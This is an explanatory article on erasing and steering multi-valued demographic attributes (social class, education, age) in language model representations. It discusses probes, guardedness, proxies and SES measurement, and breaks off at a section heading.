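# Erasing and steering multi-valued demographic attributes in language models: class, education, age and their proxies

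## What it means to erase or steer an attribute, and what counts as a proxy

At each layer, or stage of its computation, a language model encodes the text it receives as vectors, which are ordered lists of several thousand numbers each. These vectors are the model's *representations* of the text at that layer. Representations of a conversation often make it possible to predict things about the writer, including things the writer never mentioned. *Concept erasure* means changing representations so that nobody can predict a given attribute from them, while keeping the other information they hold. *Steering* means changing representations so that the model acts as if the attribute had a chosen value.

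Researchers built most of these methods for attributes with two values, usually gender coded as male or female. Social class, education and age don't fit this format well because they take several values or a continuous range. They also overlap, since education helps to predict income and class consists partly of both.

### A chatbot and a flight to Hawaii

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) illustrate most of the basic ideas with an example in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-source chatbot whose representations are 5,120 numbers long. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. The researchers then set its internal representation of the user to low socioeconomic status (SES), a person's social and economic position, usually measured by education, income and occupation.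 The chatbot then said that no direct flights were available.

To find such information, the researchers trained *probes*. A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts an attribute from representations. Their probes were linear. Each one multiplied the 5,120 numbers by fixed weights, added up the results and converted the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the user was of lower rather than middle or upper SES. The weights form a vector, *v*, which points roughly in the direction in which lower-SES users' representations differ from everyone else's. To steer the model, the researchers replaced the representation *x* with *x* + *Nv*, where *N* sets how strongly to steer, and let the model continue.

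Erasure would instead remove from the same vectors whatever separates lower-, middle- and upper-SES users, so that a new probe trained on the edited representations did no better than repeating one constant guess. *Leakage* is how well a probe can still predict the attribute after erasure. *Utility* is how well the edited representations still serve other tasks, such as recognising that the question concerns flights and that the destination is Hawaii. Leakage figures mean little without utility figures. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* that making all representations identical removes any attribute perfectly, but also removes all other information.

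### Reasons for removal, and the law

People want to remove these attributes because they should arguably carry no weight in some decisions. Chen and colleagues mention college admissions, hiring, loan approvals and insurance. Advice is a newer concern, since people now ask chatbots legal and salary questions like those that *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines. Withholding the attribute from the model, which the fairness literature calls "fairness through unawareness", does little good. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that other features, alone or in combination, also encode the attribute.

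European Union law protects age more explicitly than class or education. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (Roy, Rizou and colleagues, 2025) reviews the protected grounds. The EU treaties list age, along with sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation, but not socioeconomic status (SES) or education. A directive of 2000 also bans age discrimination at work. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions social origin and property, but it binds only the EU's own bodies, and member states when they implement EU law. Ten of the 27 member states protect some ground related to SES in national law, under names such as "social origin" or "economic vulnerability".

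The gap does not clearly extend to the rest of the world. The WORLD Policy Analysis Center's *Age Discrimination at Work* (2023) reports that 64% of countries prohibited at least some age discrimination at work as of 2021. The center gives the same figure for countries that address both gender and social class at work, though it defines class broadly and counts laws that refer to caste, property or education. According to Davies (2022) in the *Guardian*, De Schutter, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, thinks governments that hesitate over class do so mainly because poverty, unlike race or age, is not a fixed identity. He replies that poverty is still a trap that people may find hard to leave.

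### Kinds of attribute

Attributes differ in the structure of their values, and erasure methods differ in how much of that structure they can use. A *two-valued* attribute is a yes-or-no label. An *unordered* attribute, such as employment status (student, retired, self-employed and so on), has several values with no ranking. An *ordered* attribute has ranked values, and a *continuous* attribute has values on a numerical scale. A *vector-valued* attribute consists of several scores for each person. All of these except two-valued attributes are *multi-valued attributes*.

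Age is continuous. Education is ordered if recorded as the highest qualification and close to continuous if counted in years of schooling. Class can take several forms, depending on who measures it. Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, reviewed 152 psychology articles and found 147 different procedures for measuring SES. Education made up 27% of the indicators, income or poverty 23% and occupation 16%. Class is vector-valued if researchers keep such indicators separate, continuous if they add them up, and ordered if they sort people into lower, middle and upper.

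Most datasets divide all three attributes into categories. The table lists the groups used by Chen and colleagues alongside those in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the long-term effects of personalised language models, and *Health differentials in the older population of England*, which sorts people by the occupational classes used in British official statistics.

| Attribute | Study | Groups |
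|---|---|---|
| Age | Chen and colleagues | Under 13; 13–17; 18–64; over 64 |
| Age | *Tailored to you* | 18–24; 25–34; 35–44; 45–54; 55–64; 65 and over |
| Education | Chen and colleagues | Some schooling; high school; college and beyond |
| Education | *Tailored to you* | Less than secondary; secondary; some college; undergraduate degree; postgraduate degree; doctorate |
| Education | *Health differentials in the older population of England* | Degree; exams at about 18; exams at 16; foreign qualifications; none |
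| Class | Chen and colleagues | Lower; middle; upper |
| Class | *Health differentials in the older population of England* | Managerial and professional; intermediate; small employers and self-employed; lower supervisory and technical; semi-routine |

Some of these groups have no clear rank. "Foreign qualifications" could mean any level of education, and a self-employed plumber does not clearly rank above or below an office clerk.

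Cutting a scale into groups also loses information, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note about erasure methods that need categories. Under the four age groups in the table, a 19-year-old user and a 63-year-old user have the same label. An eraser that learns from those labels can therefore remove the label completely and still leave the difference between 19 and 63 in place. *One-hot coding*, the usual way to give categories to an algorithm, discards the order as well. It represents a label with *k* values as *k* zero-or-one indicators, one for each value, so "some college" is exactly as far from "doctorate" as from "undergraduate degree".

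### Three standards of complete removal

Researchers mean different things when they say an attribute has been completely removed. Much of the literature uses *guardedness*, which means that no predictor in a given family predicts the attribute better than a constant guess. The strength of this guarantee depends on which predictors the family includes.

*Linear guardedness* means guardedness against linear probes. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an erasure method of the same name, proved that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when its average is the same for every value of the attribute. For a continuous attribute such as age in years, if the probes are scored by squared error, the corresponding condition is zero covariance between age and each number in the representation.

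*Statistical independence* is a stricter standard. The whole distribution of representations, not just its average, must be the same at every value of the attribute, so that no probe of any kind beats a constant guess. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) aim for this standard in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, while preserving as much other information as independence permits. Their guarantees assume that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, an assumption that is hard to defend for class, education and age. When it fails, they note, perfect erasure and perfect preservation cannot both be achieved.

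*Output independence* requires the distribution of the model's answers to be the same at every value of the attribute. For example, among people who ask about Hawaii, the model must mention direct flights to lower-SES users as often as to upper-SES users.

Statistical independence entails linear guardedness because it defeats all probes, including linear ones. It also entails output independence by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which no computation can yield more information about the attribute than its input contains. This second result holds only if the answer depends on the user solely through the edited representations. A chatbot holds a separate vector for each piece of text at each layer, so if the edit covers only one position, later layers can recover the attribute from the others.

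Independence across a population also need not hold within each part of it. Suppose a model mentions direct flights only to lower-SES business travellers and upper-SES holidaymakers. If half of each class travels on business, the answers across all travellers are independent of SES. Yet every traveller would have received a different answer if they had belonged to the other class.

Linear guardedness guarantees much less. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows this with four clusters of points in a plane, one in each quadrant. If the clusters are equal in size, with lower-SES users around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and upper-SES users around (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both groups have their average at the origin and no straight line separates them, so linear probes fail. But a simple classifier with four possible outputs can identify a point's quadrant,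 which determines the user's status. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such leakage cannot occur when the attribute and the output each have only two values. This result gives little reassurance about language models, which choose each word from a vocabulary of many thousands.

A model's outputs can be independent of an attribute even if its representation meets neither condition, because a model can encode an attribute without using it. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of face images, from which an algorithm could probably predict skin colour even though many applications built on those images don't use it. Equal answers to thirty questions are therefore evidence about those thirty questions, whereas independence in the representation would cover any question asked later.

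### Proxies and constituents

A *proxy* is a feature, other than the attribute itself, that partly predicts the attribute. The standard example is the postcode, which predicts ethnicity in a segregated city and class in most cities. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates two meanings of the word. *Capacity* is how accurately the feature can recreate the attribute, and *use* is whether the feature influences the decision. Capacity comes in degrees, and Tschantz warns that it can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could "go proxy fishing" and call almost any feature a proxy.

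Weerts and colleagues build a legal test on the same distinction. They argue that an algorithm is inherently discriminatory under EU law if it contains a criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex, and uses that criterion to someone's disadvantage. Of the standards above, the conditions on the representation limit capacity, while output independence limits use.

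Some definitions of a proxy are causal and narrower. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) separates the protected attribute from proxies such as a person's name or the languages spoken at home, and traces the causal paths from the attribute through them. The broad statistical definition is the relevant one for erasure, because a probe can use any association, whatever its cause.

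Income is a *constituent* of class, while a postcode is not. A rich person who moves to a poor district stays in the same class, but if their income collapses, their class changes too, by definition. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues similarly that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, and that it is a mistake to model them as separate things that one could change without changing the status.

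For SES, Antonoplis puts the relation as an equation in which status is the result:

SES = β₁ · income + β₂ · education + β₃ · occupation + … + δ

Here the β's are weights and δ stands for constituents that nobody measured. In this model, graduating from college raises SES directly, even if income doesn't change. This is the more common view, but *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) sets out two alternatives. SES may be an underlying social position that has income and education as its effects, or a position that resources produce and that in turn affects things like perceived standing. If income is only an effect of SES, it is closer to a proxy. Anyone who wants to erase class has to choose between these views first, and they can't do so from the data alone, because models with quite different meanings can fit the same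 correlations equally well.

The two relations can also form a chain. Roy and colleagues wanted to study wealth, but their dataset did not record it, so they used capital gains instead. Capital gains are a proxy for wealth, and wealth is a constituent of SES.

What an eraser can keep depends on whether it is dealing with a proxy or a constituent. A postcode is a proxy for class, so an eraser can be designed to remove its information about class and keep the rest, such as which bus lines run nearby. For a constituent, this goal can be contradictory. If income is part of what SES means, a chatbot's representation of a user cannot include the fact that they earn $25,000 a year and also be independent of their SES. Education is both an attribute in its own right and a constituent of class, so erasing class in full means erasing education as well. Age is not a constituent of class on any of these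 definitions, but it can be a proxy for it.

Summing income, education and occupation into one score does not avoid the difficulty. A representation that is jointly independent of all three is also independent of the score, but the reverse is not true. Someone with a high income and little schooling can have the same score as someone with a doctorate and a low income, and a representation that is independent of the score may still separate them perfectly. This difference can matter a good deal. Antonoplis notes that in the 2016 US presidential election, Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, and those with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton.

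## How education, income, occupation and age are related in populations

Education, income and occupation are the usual measures of socioeconomic status (SES), but they cover only part of it. *Socioeconomic Status (SES) and Health at Midlife* (Miech and Hauser, 2000) defines SES as the placement of people or households by their capacity to create or consume goods that their society values. That definition covers wealth, houses, cars and degrees from elite universities, and a full account would need hundreds of measures. Researchers rely on the three main ones partly to compare findings across studies. *Dimensions of Social Stratification and Their Relation to Mortality* (Hoffmann, Kröger and colleagues, 2019) relates them to the labour market, where education is what people bring, occupation is the position they hold, and income is what they get in return.

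Education affects which jobs people get, and jobs affect pay, so the three are correlated. The strength of these correlations limits how well anyone can infer one from another.

### Turning occupations into scores

Years of schooling and dollars of income are already numbers, but "dentist" is not. In 1961 the American sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan published an index that gave every occupation a score. Nakao and Treas (1992), in *The 1989 Socioeconomic Index of Occupations*, describe how it worked. Duncan started from a 1947 survey in which Americans rated the standing of various occupations, 45 of which matched categories in the 1950 census. For these 45, Duncan fitted a regression of the form

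share of "good" or "excellent" ratings ≈ a + b₁ · E + b₂ · I

where E is the share of men in the occupation with at least four years of high school, and I is the share who earned $3,500 or more in 1949. Duncan adjusted both shares for the ages of the men, then applied the weights to all the other occupations in the census, including those that nobody had rated. The scores ran from about 2 for labourers in shipbuilding to 96 for dentists, according to the encyclopedia article *Occupational Status*.

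A Duncan score describes an occupation rather than a person, so a dentist with few patients still scores 96. Because the score is calculated from education and income averages, some of its correlation with a person's own education and income comes from how it is defined. A composite SES score from the 1960 US census had a cruder version of this problem. If a household's main earner reported no occupation, their education score was also used as their occupation score, according to the rules reproduced by Social Explorer, a census data provider.

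The weights also depend on whose education and income go into them. Nakao and Treas repeated the exercise with ratings of 740 job titles from 1989. Education and income accounted for 61% to 76% of the variation in prestige, depending on the version, and education counted for more than income. Duncan had found the two about equally important, and Nakao and Treas attributed the difference partly to his use of data on men only. Hauser and Warren (1996), in *Socioeconomic Indexes for Occupations*, found that many common occupations, especially those held by women, don't fit the usual relationship between prestige, education and earnings. They concluded that composite indexes of occupational status were "scientifically obsolete".

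Sociologists continued to use occupational status scales. Hout, Smith and Marsden (2015), in *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes*, produced a new American index from ratings collected in 2012. The most popular scale in Europe is ISEI, which Ganzeboom, Graaf and Treiman (1992) introduced in *A Standard International Socio Economic Index of Occupational Status*. Oesch, Lipps and colleagues (2024) point out in *Occupational earning potential* that ISEI is in effect a weighted average of an occupation's education and income, and they propose ranking occupations by median earnings alone. Their scale correlates at 0.90 with the current version of ISEI and at 0.81 with the original, but the choice of scale still affects results. Across twelve European countries, the earnings scale explained 28% of the variation in individual earnings, and ISEI explained 23%. The correlation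 between fathers' and sons' occupations was higher with ISEI (0.35) than with the earnings scale (0.26).

### How strongly the indicators correlate

The best-known comparison is Geyer, Hemström and colleagues' *Education, income, and occupational class cannot be used interchangeably in social epidemiology* (2006). Their Swedish data linked the census to the death register for about 4 million residents aged 25 to 64. Their German data covered 147,264 people and came from a public health insurer in the Mettmann district. They calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 if two indicators put everyone in the same order and 0 if the two orders have no overall tendency to agree.

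Later studies used the same statistic. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 496,658 people aged 35 to 84 from Finnish population registers. *Socioeconomic indicators in epidemiologic research* (d'Errico, Ricceri and colleagues, 2017) harmonised data on 518,061 adults in eleven groups from six European countries and Australia. Only three of the groups had income data.

In the United States, Braveman, Cubbin and colleagues (2001), in *Measuring socioeconomic status/position in studies of racial/ethnic disparities*, surveyed 10,055 women in California who had recently given birth. Education and income were moderately correlated, to a degree that varied with ethnicity, and the researchers concluded that education is not an acceptable proxy for income in such diverse populations. Braveman, Cubbin and colleagues (2005), in *Socioeconomic Status in Health Research*, extended the analysis to five large surveys,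 measuring income relative to the poverty line. The overall correlations between education and income ranged from 0.41 to 0.67. The table includes their most recent national survey, with 255,896 respondents, and a later round of the California survey.

| Population | Education and occupation | Education and income | Occupation and income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, ages 25–64 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.51 | Geyer and colleagues |
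| Mettmann district, Germany | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.11 | Geyer and colleagues |
| Finland, ages 35–84 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Lausanne, Switzerland | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.34 | d'Errico and colleagues |
| Ireland, ages 50 and over | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.25 | d'Errico and colleagues |
| United States, ages 18–74 | – | 0.48 | – | Braveman and colleagues |
| Mothers in California | – | 0.67 | – | Braveman and colleagues |

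Education and occupation correlate at about 0.5 in all five places with data on both. Correlations with income vary much more. The German ones are probably too low. Many of the people insured in Mettmann had no classifiable education, occupation or income, and Geyer and colleagues suspect that this weakened the correlations.

How strongly education and occupation are correlated depends at least as much on who is in the sample as on the country. d'Errico and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 in a random sample of people in Porto, but only 0.08 among French women recruited through the national school system. Only about 5% of those women were in the lowest education group, and when nearly everyone in a sample is well educated, education varies too little to predict much. The same caution applies to any self-selected population, including the users of a chatbot.

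Differences between ethnic groups can raise the overall correlation between education and income, because some groups have more of both than others. In the Californian survey the correlation was 0.67 overall, but within ethnic groups it ranged from 0.35 for immigrant Latina women to 0.59 for Black women. Income also differs between groups with the same schooling. In a national survey from 1989–1994, adults with exactly twelve years of schooling had an average family income of $37,853 if they were white, $30,945 if they were Mexican American and $25,337 if they were Black. Wealth differed even more. Among the fifth of American households with the lowest incomes in 2000, those headed by white people had on average more than 400 times the wealth of those headed by Black people.

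Whether a study measures status by income or education can reverse its conclusion. Mexican Americans in a national survey had 2.16 times the odds of white Americans of reporting fair or poor health. When Braveman and colleagues adjusted for income, the ratio fell to 1.44. When they adjusted for years of education instead, it fell to 0.89, so Mexican Americans appeared healthier than white Americans with similar education. The choice of measure changed the significance, size or direction of ethnic disparities in 10 of the 23 health indicators they examined.

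### One dimension, several, or a set of relations

In 1937 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld argued for what he called the interchangeability of indices. According to Geyer and colleagues, he found that when he studied how social position relates to an outcome, many different indicators gave similar results, so one could replace another. Many later researchers took this to mean that education, income and occupation are all signs of one underlying social position.

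Correlations alone can hardly refute this view. Suppose a single hidden position produces all three indicators, each with its own random error. The correlation between any two indicators is then the product of their correlations with the hidden position, which gives three equations with three unknowns. Solving them for the Swedish figures gives a position that correlates at 0.95 with occupation, 0.58 with education and 0.54 with income. The German figures give 0.83 with education, 0.70 with occupation and 0.16 with income. Both solutions reproduce the observed correlations exactly, as a single dimension can for most sets of three positive correlations. But the dimension is almost the same as occupation in Sweden, while in Germany it is mainly education and has very little to do with income.

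Geyer and colleagues estimated how education, income and occupation each related to diabetes, heart attacks and death from any cause, first separately and then with the other two held constant. Each indicator still had an effect on every outcome after this adjustment, which the researchers took as evidence that the three measure different things.

That inference is uncertain, because three error-prone measures of the same social position would also each keep an effect, as each corrects some of the error in the others. Better evidence is that the strongest predictor changed with the outcome. It was education for diabetes and income for death from any cause. If health depended only on one hidden position, the relative weights of the three indicators should be the same for every outcome. This evidence is not conclusive either, since people who fall seriously ill often lose income, which could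 exaggerate the link between income and death.

The evidence for treating occupation as a separate dimension is the weakest, at least for health. Miech and Hauser studied 6,875 people who graduated from high school in Wisconsin in 1957 and were 53 or 54 when surveyed. After they adjusted for education, most measures of occupational standing added little or nothing to predictions of health. In the Swedish data, occupation's effect on mortality also became very modest after adjustment for education and income. The Wisconsin result may not extend to people who never finished high school or to ethnic minorities, since the sample had almost none of either.

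Other sociologists favor relational theories, which define class by people's dealings with one another at work rather than by a ranking such as SES, the composite of income, education and occupation. Robert Erikson and John Goldthorpe's scheme, which d'Errico and colleagues describe, separates employers, the self-employed and employees. It then divides employees by their contracts, from those with autonomy, job security and career prospects to those who exchange effort for wages under close supervision. Erik Olin Wright's scheme uses self-employment, number of employees, authority over others and expertise. Li and Singelmann (1999), in *Social Mobility among Men*, call Wright's approach neo-Marxian and Goldthorpe's Weberian, after Max Weber, who defined classes by their members' access to economic resources.

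Under either scheme, three plumbers with the same training and income can belong to three different classes if one employs other plumbers, one works alone and one works for a firm. All three would have the same Duncan score.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu classified people by how much they had of several kinds of capital, chiefly economic capital, such as money and property, and cultural capital, such as qualifications and cultivated taste. Both the total and the mix matter. A professor and a factory owner may have similar totals but live, vote and talk differently, because the professor has mostly cultural capital and the owner mostly economic. Measuring class this way requires at least two numbers per person, which makes class a vector-valued attribute.

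### People whose ranks disagree

In the 1950s, the American sociologist Gerhard Lenski drew attention to people who rank high on one indicator and low on another, such as a poorly paid scholar or a rich builder who left school early. Sociologists call this *status inconsistency*. If all the indicators reflect one dimension, these mismatches are mostly measurement error. Lenski thought the mismatch itself could affect how people behave, and Geyer and colleagues mention a suggestion that it carries its own health risks.

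When two measures are moderately correlated, many people are above the median on one and below it on the other. Education and income correlate at 0.48 in the American survey. If they follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, this mismatch affects about a third of people, compared with half if there were no correlation. At 0.67, the highest correlation in the table, it would still affect about a quarter.

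*The social gradient in work and health*, a study of 1,819 employees in Switzerland, found that 24.3% of those with a university degree were in the lowest of three job levels, below supervisors and managers. Of those with no more than compulsory schooling, 10.8% were supervisors. The first figure probably overstates the mismatch between education and job level, because the lowest level included 69% of all employees and may have included specialists who had no staff to supervise.

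### Neighbourhoods as stand-ins

Researchers who don't know a person's income often use the average for the area where they live. Moss, Johnson and colleagues (2021) tested this practice in *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*, using census records for about 3.47 million American adults. They split household incomes at the national median and did the same for the median incomes of census tracts (small statistical areas) and counties.

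Household income correlated only weakly with the income of a person's tract (0.232) and county (0.157). The corresponding correlations were 0.225 and 0.150 for having a college degree, and only 0.048 and 0.028 for being unemployed. Guessing each person's income group from their tract would have been wrong 38% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing at random.

Correlations between individual and tract-level measures are bound to be low. Everyone in a tract gets the same area value, so the correlation could reach 1 only if all the residents of each tract were alike. This loss of information can also weaken associations with outcomes. The odds of dying over the next seven years were about a third as high for people with above-median household incomes as for those below the median (an odds ratio of 0.318), but the odds ratio for residents of above-median tracts was 0.782. *Patterns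 of social inequalities across pregnancy and birth outcomes* likewise found much weaker differences by neighbourhood income than by mothers' education or household income.

An area measure can even have the opposite association with an outcome from the same measure taken on individuals. In the study by Moss and colleagues, unemployed people were less likely to die than people with jobs, but residents of areas with high unemployment were more likely to die than residents of other areas. Age may explain some of this, because unemployed people are younger on average and the researchers did not adjust for age.

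A postcode on its own is therefore a poor guide to one person's class, although it may add something to other clues.

### Age and birth cohort

Age is related to education mainly through year of birth. In the Finnish registers, 75.1% of women aged 60 to 84 in 1995 had no more than lower secondary schooling, compared with 34.5% of women aged 35 to 59. For men, the figures were 69.6% and 35.6%. The older group had grown up when fewer people stayed at school.

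The meaning of a qualification can also change from one generation to the next, which d'Errico and colleagues call a major problem in using education to measure social position. For his index, Duncan counted the men in each occupation who had finished high school, a fairly select group in 1950. Nakao and Treas wanted a threshold that a similar share of people had reached by 1980, so they chose at least one year of college. A high school diploma therefore suggests a higher social position for an 80-year-old than for a 30-year-old.

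Income, by contrast, typically rises from the start of a career into middle age and falls at retirement. The Finnish data show the later fall, with average incomes of €23,197 for men aged 35 to 59 and €17,154 for men aged 60 to 84. But the two groups were also born at different times and had different schooling, so the gap doesn't measure how a person's income changes with age.

An ordinary correlation measures only an overall upward or downward trend, so it can miss the curved relationship between age and income. Suppose a population has equal numbers of people aged 25, 45 and 65, and everyone earns $45,000 at 45 and $25,000 at the other two ages. The correlation between age and income is zero, yet income still shows whether someone is 45. A low published correlation between age and income therefore doesn't mean that income reveals nothing about age.

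Age also affects the correlations among the other indicators, and does so differently for men and women. Hoffmann and colleagues report these rank correlations for Finland:

| Group | Education and occupation | Education and income | Occupation and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, 35–59 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Women, 60–84 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Men, 35–59 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Men, 60–84 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

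The correlation between education and income is 0.47 in the whole sample, higher than in three of these four groups. One likely reason is that the older Finns had both less schooling and less income, so combining the age groups strengthens the correlation. Among people of working age, combining ages can weaken it instead, because a 55-year-old who left school at 16 may well earn more than a 25-year-old graduate.

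The indicators are harder to interpret at the two ends of adult life. A student of 20 has not finished their education and may have almost no income, whatever their family background or prospects. A retired person has no current occupation, so Hoffmann and colleagues used the last one on record. Even in mid-career, one year's income is only a sample of lifetime income, though a fairly good one. Stockholm University's *Can your class predict your lifetime income?* reports that, in a study of Swedes born between 1943 and 1947, annual earnings generally captured lifetime economic inequality better than class did.

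The indicators predict one another better in combination than separately. In the full Finnish sample, occupation alone accounts for about 28% of the variation in people's education ranks, and adding income raises this to about 35%. Most of the variation in education is still unexplained, so education can't stand in for class. But the overlap is large enough that removing all information about occupation and income from such data would also remove some information about education.

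## Whether language models represent class, education and age

Class, education and age can be erased from a language model only if the model represents them. The correlations described above hold among people, but a language model learns from text. What it learns about these attributes depends on how people write about them and on how people of different classes and ages write. Researchers first looked for this information in the vectors of single words, and later in the vectors that chatbots compute from whole conversations.

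### Class in word embeddings

A word embedding is an older, simpler kind of language model that gives each word one fixed vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) used embeddings to study what class meant in twentieth-century books. It trained a separate embedding for each decade, with 300 numbers per word, on five-word sequences from Google's collection of digitised books.

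To find a direction for affluence, they took pairs of opposites, subtracted one vector from the other and averaged the results over 42 pairs:

affluence = average of (rich − poor), (wealthy − impoverished), (luxury − cheap), …

They built directions for education ("literate" minus "illiterate"), cultivation ("refined" minus "unrefined"), status, morality, gender and employment in the same way. The employment direction runs from worker to owner, so it is closer to relational theories of class than to a ranking of jobs. A word's score on a direction is the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the direction. The score is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point opposite ways.

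As a check, 398 Americans rated 59 items, such as steak, golf and nannies, on a scale from working class to upper class. Their average ratings correlated with the affluence scores at 0.53 in an embedding of recent books, and at 0.57 and 0.58 in embeddings of web pages and news. The correlations for gender were much higher, from 0.76 to 0.90, perhaps partly because the survey asked about class while the direction measures only affluence. Directions built from a single word pair did worse, correlating with the ratings at only about 0.2 on average, so "rich minus poor" alone would be an unreliable guide to what an eraser should remove.

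Most of the angles between the directions changed little over the century. Education, cultivation and morality stayed close together and nearly at right angles to employment, while affluence and status were somewhat related to both that group and employment. Class takes up several dimensions even in this simple kind of model, because these directions don't all lie in one plane. Employment and cultivation were 90° apart, and status was 85.5° from cultivation and 79.3° from employment. If status lay between them in the same plane, its two angles would add up to 90°.

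Education was the exception to this stability. In the 1900s, the affluence direction was closest to cultivation and status, and had only a weak positive relation to education. By the 1990s, education was closer to affluence than any of the other directions were. Kozlowski and colleagues also predicted the affluence scores of the 50,000 most common words from their education and cultivation scores. Among equally cultivated words, those with more educated connotations had slightly lower affluence scores in the first half of the century, but clearly higher ones by the 1990s. How much education and class overlap in a model therefore depends on when its training text was written.

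The overlap between attributes in word embeddings can also differ from their overlap among people. Affluence was slightly associated with femininity in the embeddings, although American men earned more and owned more than women. In books from the 1900s, words such as "perfume" and "jewels" scored as both rich and feminine. Census correlations therefore can't replace measurements on the model itself. The embeddings also have limits, since people who write books are a fairly elite group, and the vectors capture the connotations of words rather than facts about the people who use them.

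### Probes on a chatbot's representations

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot's representations contained information about the user. They found no suitable collection of conversations labelled with the user's age, education and socioeconomic status (SES), so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides of the conversations. Their instructions named the user's group and told the chatbot to make the conversation reflect it. This produced 4,000 conversations for age, 4,500 for education and 3,000 for SES.

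The researchers then asked a stronger model, GPT-4, to infer the labels from the text. It agreed with the assigned label for 88% of the age conversations and 95% of the socioeconomic status ones. Most disagreements about age were between neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. The researchers reported no figure for education because GPT-4 could not reliably infer a user's education unless the conversation stated it. GPT-4 also seldom found signs of any attribute other than the assigned one. The training data is therefore clean, but it lacks the overlap between education and class that real users have, so high accuracy on these conversations doesn't show that a probe can distinguish the two.

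Each attribute had three or four groups, and the researchers trained a separate linear probe to distinguish each group from all the others. The probe for adults, for example, learned to separate them from users of all other ages combined. This approach, called *one-versus-rest*, treats the groups as unordered.

They trained two sets of probes on vectors from different positions in the text. For the *reading probes*, they added "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute) after the user's last message and took the vector at the final word, where the chatbot is about to name the attribute. For the *control probes*, which they intended for steering, they took the vector at the end of the user's message, with nothing added. On the 20% of conversations held back for testing, the reading probes' accuracy at the best layer was 0.98 for age, 0.96 for education and 0.97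 for SES. The control probes were slightly less accurate.

Accuracy generally rose from earlier to later layers. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text, but it is weak evidence. The reading probes use the vector of the word "is", which starts out the same in every conversation and changes with the conversation only as layers copy in information from earlier words. Accuracy would therefore rise whether the chatbot was building a representation of the user or only collecting words that hint at the user's demographics.

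### What the wording gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested the second possibility by comparing a probe with a *floor*, the accuracy that a classifier can reach from simple features of the input without any language model. The features were counts of single words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters, with less weight on those that appear in many conversations. Garg trained the classifier on the same synthetic conversations, again holding back a fifth for testing.

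| Attribute | Always guessing the most common group | Reading probes | Control probes | Word and character counts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| SES | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |

A classifier that counted words and characters did about as well as probes that read the chatbot's internal state. All three reading probes fall within the classifier's interval, and all three control probes fall below its central estimate. The classifier did nearly as well or better when it was given only the user's side of the conversation, so the clues were in what the imaginary users wrote.

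Some of those clues came from the chatbot that wrote the conversation. A classifier trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested on those by Llama-2-Chat scored 0.88 for age and 0.90 for SES, while one trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored 0.93 and 0.97. Garg could not run this comparison for education because the released data contain no education conversations by Llama-2-Chat. For education, a classifier using simple counts identified the assigned label 97% of the time, but GPT-4 often could not. The classifier may have learned GPT-3.5's habits when playing a particular role, rather than anything a reader would recognise as a sign of education.

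Given Garg's result, the published accuracies cannot establish whether the chatbot infers who its user is. A chatbot that worked out each user's age would score about 0.98 on this test, and so would one that merely carried the user's vocabulary forward, because the floor leaves almost no room for a higher score. Other findings hold up under the same method. The spelling of place names accounts for 61% of the variation in the places' coordinates worldwide, while published probes on Llama 2 account for 88% to 91%. To settle the question for user attributes, researchers would need conversations in which the wording doesn't give the attribute away. The intervention experiment by Chen and colleagues offers separate evidence, because they changed the representation and observed the answers.

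The distinction matters less for erasure, because a probe can exploit leftover vocabulary as easily as it can exploit the model's judgement about the user. The accuracies show that these conversations leave plenty to erase, but they probably overstate how much there is with real users, who don't write in order to display their class. On real conversations, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* found that probes beat simple guessing in some of the later layers, except for education in one combination of model and dataset.

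Another weakness of the original probes is that they assign every user to a group, even one who has revealed nothing. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reused the sentence about the user but added a "no information" class, trained on introductions without demographic details. Such a probe can at least learn to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence of middle SES, for example.

### Whether linear probes are enough

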